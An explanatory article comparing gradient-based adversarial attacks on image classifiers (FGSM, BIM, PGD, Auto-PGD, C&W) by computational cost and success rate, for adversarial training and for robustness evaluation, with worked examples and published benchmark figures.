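# Adversarial attack methods compared by computational cost and success rate, for training and for verification

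## What do training and verification each require of an attack?

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. During training, developers repeatedly attack their own model and train it on the correct label for each altered input, so that later attacks succeed less often. After training, they attack it to measure how often it still fails. The best-known attacks differ in the computation they need by a factor of almost 100,000, and those that need the most are impractical for training.

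Three sets of labelled images recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as animals and vehicles. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Classifiers, gradients and small changes

A classifier takes an input x and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. For an image, x is the list of pixel values, scaled to between 0 and 1. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model, with parameters θ, does on an input x whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y.

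Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. Many attacks choose these adjustments using the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Computing it takes a forward pass, which evaluates the model on x, and then a backward pass, which carries derivatives from the loss back to the input.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define adversarial examples as inputs that someone designed to force a machine-learning system into an error. In most work the altered input must also lie within a distance ε of a natural one. Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is x + δ. Four norms measure its size:

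- ℓ0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute values of the entries.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of δ.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value of any single entry.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change an attack may make to an input, and it means little without a specified norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Shifting every entry by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget for that dataset, produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Switching one entry from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The shift across the whole image is therefore about 32 times smaller than the single-entry change in ℓ∞ but about 96 times larger in ℓ1.

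Norm budgets are a crude model of real attackers. Someone disguising malware, for example, needs to keep the program working but doesn't need to keep the edit small. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

### Two ways to pose the search

A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst error within ε:

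> maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the closest error:

> minimise ‖δ‖p over all δ for which the model's label for x + δ differs from y

Both problems also require x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares 102 attack implementations, describes a single trade-off behind both problems, in which increasing the loss makes the model more confidently wrong but requires a bigger change to the image.

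*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why finding the closest error is harder than finding the worst one. A limit on the size of δ is easy to enforce, because whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the algorithm can move δ back to the nearest permitted point, which is called projection. The condition that the label be wrong can't be enforced this way. Attacks usually add a misclassification term to the objective instead, weighted by a constant c, and then search for a good c. If c is too small, the result does not fool the model, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c varied from one digit to the next between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, so an attack of this type has to repeat its whole optimisation for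 several values of c on every image. Their own attack, DDN, avoids the search by shrinking the norm of δ by 5% at each step if the current input already fools the model and enlarging it by 5% if not.

Either formulation can be converted into the other with extra computation. A fixed-budget attack can find small changes if it is rerun with different values of ε, which is how Cinà and colleagues put both families on the same scale. A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the success rate at every ε, by counting the distances that fall below each value.

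An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at a particular one. In malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe untargeted attacks as faster but often less accurate than running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The targeted approach takes nine attacks per image when there are ten classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they targeted only a random sample of 100.

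### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be a full list of probabilities or just the winning label. Gray-box settings fall between these two, but the term is used inconsistently. In *Improving Resilience And Robustness In Artificial Intelligence Systems Through Adversarial Training*, Brunner, Reif and Rejzek classify the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) as gray-box, although Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network and its parameters.

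Developers who attack their own model have white-box access, and Carlini and colleagues argue that they should use it. The argument rests on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a design must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the reverse is not always true.

### An attack at every update

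Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that the developer generates afresh as the model learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as a min-max problem:

> minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over inputs x and labels y drawn from the data. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is training. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues trace the min-max form to 2015 work by Huang and co-authors, who already held that finding strong adversarial examples was the key. Mądry and colleagues showed that a multi-step attack could solve the inner problem well enough to make the scheme work.

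In each update, the training program draws a batch of images and attacks each one using the model's current parameters. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered images, adjusts θ, and discards those images. Because the adjustment changes the model slightly, the attack has to start again at the next update. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this method: at a point where the inner problem reaches its maximum, the ordinary gradient with respect to θ also shows how to reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions fail for real networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and that their attack finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on their observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during this training.

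Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image at each update. An attack of K gradient steps adds K more pairs of passes, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. According to Bai and colleagues, it usually takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, which by this arithmetic corresponds to attacks of 2 to 29 steps.

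### Two meanings of "verification"

Brunner and colleagues, who write for reliability engineers, use "verification" to mean attacking a neural network and recording how often it errs. Computer scientists usually reserve the word for proof. The first kind, empirical verification, tests a finished model with attacks. The second, formal verification, either proves that no change within ε to a given input alters the model's output, or finds a change that does.

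Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving upper bounds on robustness and proofs as giving lower bounds. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3 from an image, the nearest one is at distance 0.3 or less. If a proof rules out any adversarial example within 0.1, the nearest one is more than 0.1 away. Across a test set, the true robust accuracy is at least the share of images with a proof and at most the share that survives an attack.

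Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but in 2019 they judged that proving properties of even modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable. This limit matters most for complete verifiers, which always reach a definite answer if given enough time. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a robustness proof covers only the particular images given to the prover, not new ones.

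Random testing cannot replace either method. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attack searches for the failure directly, so it can provide some information about the worst case.

### Why a miss matters more in a test

No practical attack finds every adversarial example, but an occasional miss does little harm in training. The min-max objective is an average over the dataset, and a missed image only contributes a less instructive example to one update. The same image is attacked again in the next epoch, or pass through the training data. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps from a random starting point within the perturbation budget. They see no benefit in restarting it several times per image during training,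 because each epoch brings a new random start anyway.

A training attack can miss on individual images as long as it is strong on average and the model cannot learn to make it fail systematically. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size gradient step, can fail in this way. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a large ε, it fitted that narrow set of examples and showed no resistance to PGD. When this failure happens suddenly, it is called catastrophic overfitting.

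A test attack runs once or a few times on each image, against a fixed model. Its errors can only overestimate the model's robustness. One forward pass confirms whether an adversarial example it finds really fools the model, but an image counts as robust whenever the attack finds nothing, even if a stronger attack would have succeeded. Suppose a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and withstands every permitted change on 45%. An attack that misses a tenth of the correctly classified but vulnerable images would give a robust accuracy of 49.5% instead of 45%.

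The effect is easy to see in the numbers of Mądry and colleagues for one MNIST model, attacked at ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Every row tests the same model. The share of images it gets wrong rises from 4.4% to 10.7% only because the tester uses more computation, and a stronger attack than the one in the last row might raise it further. The restarts also show that an attack's failures on vulnerable images are not independent. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success on every vulnerable image, twenty attempts would find nearly all of them, and extra steps would then add almost nothing. Some images evidently resist a given attack even when it is repeated many times.

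Testing defences with weak attacks has produced robustness results that could not be true. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could recover the label from that.

Training repeats the attack millions of times, so the settings must work unattended. A tester can inspect a failed attack, investigate why it failed, and change the loss or the step size. Carlini and colleagues consider this essential because a defence may cause gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the gradients carry no useful information, even though adversarial examples still exist. These differences are the reason for the common advice to train with attacks that need little computation and test with accurate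 ones.

### Units of cost

Cinà and colleagues wrap each model in a counter that logs every forward and backward pass. They count each pass as a query and stop an attack after 2,000 queries. For black-box attacks, a query is one call to the model, which returns an output and no gradient. Passes are a better unit than iterations, because iterations can differ widely in how much computation they require. Some implementations of C&W, for instance, make two backward passes per step where one would do, because they compute the gradients of two logits separately.

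Pass counts don't account for the size of the model. Rony and colleagues ran 100 gradient steps of DDN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 4.7 seconds. The same number of steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a much larger network, took 594 seconds.

Wall-clock time is what matters to a developer in practice, but it depends on the hardware, the batch size and the quality of the code. Within one code base, it closely tracks the number of passes. The measurements of Rony and colleagues on CIFAR-10 work out to 0.050 seconds per gradient step for C&W and 0.047 for DDN, with a batch of 1,000 images. Between code bases, the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Cinà and colleagues, about 1,990 passes took 692 seconds for the basic iterative method (BIM) in one library and 282 seconds for PGD in another. BIM and PGD are the same algorithm except for PGD's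 random start, so the software probably accounts for most of the difference. Rony and colleagues did not report times for DeepFool, an attack that treats the model as if it were linear, because their implementation ran on a CPU, one image at a time.

Memory gets the least attention, and published comparisons tend to show it indirectly, through batch size. A backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the computer must store them until then. The memory this takes grows with the size of the model and the batch. Attacks that use only forward passes don't need to store these results. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one batch on an 11-gigabyte graphics card, but split 1,000 ImageNet images into 20 batches.

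### Units of success

The attack success rate at a stated ε is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. Cinà and colleagues instead define the success rate over all inputs, which makes it one minus robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so the attack's success rate is 54.2% over all images but 47.5% over the images the model classified correctly before the attack.

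A success rate measured at one ε doesn't show how an attack performs at other values. When ε is large enough, nearly all attacks have success rates close to 100%. With no limit on the size of the change, Cinà and colleagues measured success rates of 97.6% for FGSM and 99.9% for BIM on CIFAR-10. They also scored each attack by how close its changes came to the smallest that any attack in the benchmark had found, with 100% as the best possible score. On this measure, FGSM scored 62.9% and BIM 94.6%.

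Researchers usually summarise minimum-norm attacks by the median distance, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The median doesn't reflect how large the distances are for the harder half of the images. The mean distance over successful attacks excludes hard images on which the attack fails, so those failures can lower an attack's mean. On ImageNet, the two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Rony and colleagues report a median ℓ2 distance of 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.32 for DDN with 300 steps, which favours DeepFool. The means are 0.380 for DeepFool and 0.375 for DDN, which slightly favours DDN. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, while DDN failed on none.

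The fullest description is the curve of robust accuracy against ε. It starts at the clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as the budget grows, and a better attack gives a lower curve. If the attack eventually succeeds on every image, the area under the curve equals the mean distance to the adversarial examples it found, with images that the model already got wrong counted as zero. The curve takes more computation to produce, since it requires either a minimum-norm attack or a fixed-budget attack run at many values of ε. Its area also includes budgets that may be irrelevant to a given application. The curve reflects only what the attack found, so the robust accuracy that can be proven could be far lower.

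### Counting passes for four attacks

The attacks differ widely in how many passes they need per image, not counting the final forward pass that checks the result. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass to obtain its gradient. PGD needs one such pair for each step and repeats the whole run for each restart. C&W, in the configuration that Rony and colleagues tested, takes up to 10,000 steps for each of 9 values of its constant. These counts apply to each image, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images.

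| Attack | Passes per image | One run on the CIFAR-10 test set | Adversarial training, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 20,000 | 2 times |
| PGD, 10 steps | 20 | 200,000 | 11 times |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 1,000 | 10 million | 501 times |
| C&W, 9 × 10,000 steps | 180,000 | 1.8 billion | 90,001 times |

Real runs can take more or less computation than these nominal figures. Cinà and colleagues logged 40 forward and 20 backward passes for FGSM, apparently because their procedure reruns it at different values of ε to find the smallest one that works. C&W stops early when it ceases to improve, so Rony and colleagues counted an average of 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet, compared with the nominal 90,000. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of the constant when they compared versions of their attack, which raises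 the nominal count to 400,000 passes.

Even with early stopping, C&W took 1,793 seconds to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a small network. Half an hour is acceptable for a test, but at the same speed, one epoch over the 50,000 training images would take about 25 hours. DDN with 100 steps would take four minutes per epoch on the same network. When Rony and colleagues trained a larger network against DDN, they still limited its use by training on clean images for 200 epochs and then using the attack for only the last 30.

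## How do FGSM, BIM, PGD and Auto-PGD work, and what does each extra step buy?

FGSM, BIM, PGD and Auto-PGD are fixed-budget attacks that follow the input gradient towards a higher loss. FGSM computes this gradient once. BIM recomputes it after each of several small steps, PGD adds a random starting point, and Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the search. The formulas below are for the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel change independently by up to ε, so the permitted inputs form a box centred on the original image.

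### FGSM: one step to a corner of the box

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM runs one forward and one backward pass, then takes the sign of each gradient entry, which is +1, −1, or 0 if the entry is exactly zero. It moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clips pixel values to between 0 and 1.

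The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient, then L(x + δ) is approximately L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. Each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). The predicted increase in the loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, or ε‖g‖₁.

FGSM finds the optimal perturbation when the model is linear. Suppose the score for the wrong label is w·x + b, with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and ε = 0.1. FGSM changes the three inputs by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), which raises the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. This equals ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3.5, the largest increase possible when each input can change by at most ε, because w·δ never exceeds ‖δ‖∞ · ‖w‖₁. A step along the gradient itself, scaled to meet the same limit, would change the inputs by (0.1, −0.05, 0.025) and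 raise the score by only 0.2625.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has absolute value 0.05 and ε is 0.25, FGSM shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel shifts the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35. FGSM's shift is 28 times that standard deviation, although both changes are the same size in ℓ∞.

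Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. The researchers concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly.

Later measurements weaken part of that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM example usually lie in different regions, and that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to the loss at the end of a large step. But Mądry and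 colleagues found that when ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds.

### A case where one large step fails

Consider a classifier with two labels and an input of two pixels. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, in units chosen so that ε = 1. Let z be the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the right one:

> z = u + 2v − 4v² − 1

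The model errs when z is positive. With no change to the input, z is −1 and the answer is correct. With two labels, cross-entropy rises whenever z rises, so an attack can follow the gradient of z, which is (1, 2 − 8v). At the starting point, the gradient is (1, 2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner u = 1, v = 1, where z is −2 and the model is more confident in the correct answer than it was before the attack.

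A shorter step in the same direction would also fail. Along the diagonal u = v = t, z equals 3t − 4t² − 1, which peaks at about −0.44. The box does contain adversarial examples, such as u = 1, v = 0.25, where z = 0.25. To reach them, an attack has to keep raising u but stop raising v, and the gradient at the starting point does not show this.

An attack that takes steps of 0.2 and recomputes the gradient each time follows this path:

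| Step | u | v | Direction of the next step | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | u up, v up | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | u up, v up | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | u up, v down | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | u up, v up | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | u up, v down | −0.04 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | u up (blocked), v up | 0.24 |

The fifth step fools the model, so the attack takes ten passes, compared with two for FGSM. Similar turns occur in real networks. Some of the adversarial changes that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, meaning they pointed more against that gradient than along it.

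### BIM: small steps and a clip

The basic iterative method applies this idea to images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

> x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

Each iteration computes the gradient at the current image, changes every pixel by a small amount α, and then clips the result. Clipping sets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, to the nearest permitted value.

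Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 and set the step size α to 1. They ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, which gives 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel needs ε steps to reach the edge of the box, so this rule leaves only a few steps for corrections. They chose it to keep the computation manageable.

The comparison used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and an undefended Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest values of ε. Raising ε further had almost no effect until it reached 32, and accuracy fell close to zero only around ε = 128, where the noise makes the images unrecognisable even to people. For a linear model, every increase in ε would have moved the scores further, so the plateau suggests that FGSM was overshooting. BIM caused more errors than FGSM for ε below 48, with finer changes that left the image content intact,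 but it stopped improving at larger values.

The extra steps in BIM and its successors often add little against undefended models, and matter more when the model has some resistance. For example, FGSM alone at ε = 0.3 cut the accuracy of an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on clean images from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### PGD: a random start and restarts

BIM is deterministic. Running it twice on the same image gives the same result, and if its path ends on a low peak of the loss, a rerun ends there too. PGD keeps BIM's update but begins at a random point in the box:

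> x₀ = x + a random change, uniform between −ε and ε in each pixel
>
> xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

P stands for projection onto the permitted region, which for ℓ∞ is the same as BIM's clip. For ℓ2, the attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking signs, and projection shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer. With restarts, the attack succeeds if any run makes the model misclassify the input.

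The step size and the number of steps limit how far an attack can move each pixel. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could move more than 0.4 from its random start. The allowed range is 0.6 wide at ε = 0.3, so a pixel that starts near one end can't reach the other. With 100 steps it can, which may explain part of the extra success they measured with longer runs.

To study the effect of restarts, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the peaks around any one image had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find significantly better peaks than PGD.

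Runs that reach similar losses can still end with different labels, though. If the peaks around an image have losses close to the value at which the label changes, some runs will fool the model and others won't, so restarts help. If all the peaks are well below that value, extra restarts of the same attack will rarely help.

### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step size

With a fixed step size, the attack in the two-pixel example never reaches the maximum of z = 0.25. After the fifth step, it is at u = 1, v = 0.2, with z = 0.24. The next step moves v to 0.4 and lowers z to 0.16, the one after that moves it back, and the attack alternates between these two points forever. If it returns to the better point and halves its step to 0.1, it still gains nothing, but a second halving to 0.05 takes it to the maximum at v = 0.25.

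Auto-PGD automates this procedure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to begin with large steps, which explore the box, and to finish with small ones that refine the best point. The user sets only the number of iterations, N. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD, and has two parts:

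> zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))
>
> xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Here zₖ₊₁ is the point an ordinary PGD step would reach, and η is the current step size. The attack goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This addition, called momentum, damps sudden reversals while the steps are large. In words, the procedure is:

1. Set η to 2ε, take one plain gradient step, and store whichever of the two points has the higher loss.
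2. Apply the two-part update, and replace the stored point whenever the new loss is the highest so far.
3. At each checkpoint, decide whether to halve η. If η is halved, continue from the stored point.
4. After N iterations, return the stored point.

A step of 2ε is as wide as the box, so the first step from any starting point reaches a corner. If the attack starts at the original image, that corner is the FGSM example.

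The checkpoints fall at fixed fractions of the N iterations. The first comes after 22%, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves η at each of the first seven, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64.

Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

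- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first interval of 22 updates, at least 17 must succeed for η to stay the same.
- The attack left η unchanged at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then. This catches cycles in which most updates raise the loss but the attack keeps returning to the same place.

Because the schedule depends on N, a run planned for 1,000 iterations explores for longer than one planned for 100. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher, so stopping it after 100 iterations wastes part of that computation.

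Storing the best point also prevents a common error in attack software. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last point of the search, even when an earlier one was better.

### Why cross-entropy can fail

Better steps don't help if the gradient is zero. For logits z₁, z₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

> ∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

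When the model is almost certain of the right label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to 0 too. With two classes, their size is 0.0067 if the right logit leads by 5, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ if it leads by 20. With a lead of 200, they are around 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most software uses, so the computer stores zero. The sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full-size step, but the sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it is.

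Dividing all the logits by the same positive number restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Dividing by 100, for example, reduces a lead of 200 to 2 and raises the coefficients to 0.12. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and co-authors that classifies 81.3% of clean images correctly. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD had little effect. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same 100 steps of PGD found far more errors. A developer can also make a model look robust to PGD by multiplying its logits by a large constant, which leaves its predicted labels unchanged.

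Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it depends only on the probability of the right label, so a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If the right label has probability 0.45 and a rival has 0.55, the model is wrong and the loss is 0.80. If the right label has probability 0.30 and nine others share the rest equally, the model is correct but the loss is 1.20. An attack that keeps only the point with the highest cross-entropy can therefore discard a point that the model misclassifies.

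Carlini and Wagner's loss, known as the CW loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the right one. It is positive exactly when the model errs, and it doesn't involve the softmax, so it avoids this kind of vanishing. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, however, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

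> DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The terms z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. If the right class has a logit of 10 and the next two are 8 and 3, the loss is −(10 − 8) / (10 − 3) = −0.29. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change the loss. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and becomes positive when the model misclassifies it. Because of the denominator, the loss is higher at points where the runner-up's logit is close to the right class's and far above the third, which is where the label is about to change.

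A targeted version aims at one chosen class t:

> Targeted DLR(x, y, t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4)) / 2)

The denominator has to differ here because, if the target were the third-highest class, the original denominator would equal the numerator. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, with no gradient to follow.

### Auto-PGD against fixed-step PGD

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 models from published defences against ℓ∞ attacks. They compared it with six versions of PGD, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and 5 restarts. Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding comparison, because finding the best of the six takes six times the computation of running Auto-PGD once.

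The average differences were modest. The table shows robust accuracy over all 43 models for Auto-PGD and for the fixed version that most often came out best among the six, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4:

| Loss | PGD, momentum, ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average robust accuracy under fixed-step PGD by 4.4 percentage points, about five times as much as switching from PGD to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Much of that drop came from a few models on which cross-entropy fails badly. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly the better loss for fixed-step PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 44.8% compared with 46.3% for DLR. DLR is a safer choice than the CW loss, which is also based directly on logits, because on individual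 models CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Averages also hide how much the best step size varies between models. The next table gives robust accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy loss and no momentum. The first two models are from Mądry et al. The other four are CIFAR-10 defences by Mustafa et al., by Chan et al., by Zhang and Wang, and by Atzmon et al.

| Model | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Auto-PGD |
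|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mustafa | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Chan | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Atzmon | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |

On the Mustafa model, measured robust accuracy is nearly four times as high with steps of ε/10 as with steps of 2ε. On the Chan model, the large steps make the weaker attack. Auto-PGD comes within a tenth of a point of the best setting on both models without any tuning, which seems a stronger reason to use it than its average gain of about a point.

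Auto-PGD does worse than PGD with very large steps on the Zhang and Wang model. Croce and Hein attribute most such cases to defences that mask gradients, where PGD with steps of 2ε behaves like a partly informed random search. Auto-PGD starts with equally large steps but reduces them when the loss stops rising. Step size makes no difference on the Atzmon model with cross-entropy loss, because the gradient is zero. With the CW loss, fixed-step PGD lowers the same model's robust accuracy to 40.2%.

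These results largely support the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues for their own CIFAR-10 model, since a much more careful use of the gradient found adversarial examples for only about 0.3% more of the images. The conjecture holds less well in general, because PGD as they ran it, with a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, missed most of the errors in several other defences.

### What more steps and more restarts buy

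The benefit of extra steps falls quickly after the first few. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 for three networks adversarially trained with PGD. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images.

| Dataset | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD with DLR |
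|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.93% | 53.19% | 52.42% | 52.21% | 51.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.24% | 32.36% | 31.66% | 31.41% | 30.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.56% | 15.35% | 15.29% | 15.16% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, going from FGSM's single step to 10-step PGD lowers robust accuracy by 10.7 points. The next ten steps lower it by another 0.8 points, and the thirty after that by 0.2. The early steps move the image across the box and correct errors from following the first gradient. Once a run is circling a peak in the loss, as in the two-pixel example, more steps of the same size can't raise the loss much.

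Restarts improve an attack more slowly than extra steps do, but they keep helping for longer. In the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, 60 extra steps lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and 19 extra runs (1,900 more steps) lowered it by a further 2.5. Croce and Hein note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that restarts explore the input space more widely, which makes them especially useful against models trained for robustness.

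These gains also shrink because the first few runs fool the model on most of the easy images, leaving harder ones for later runs. If a single run succeeds on a given image with probability q, then at least one of R independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^R. When q is 0.5, five runs succeed 97% of the time. When q is 0.02, 20 runs succeed only 33% of the time, and 100 runs succeed 87% of the time.

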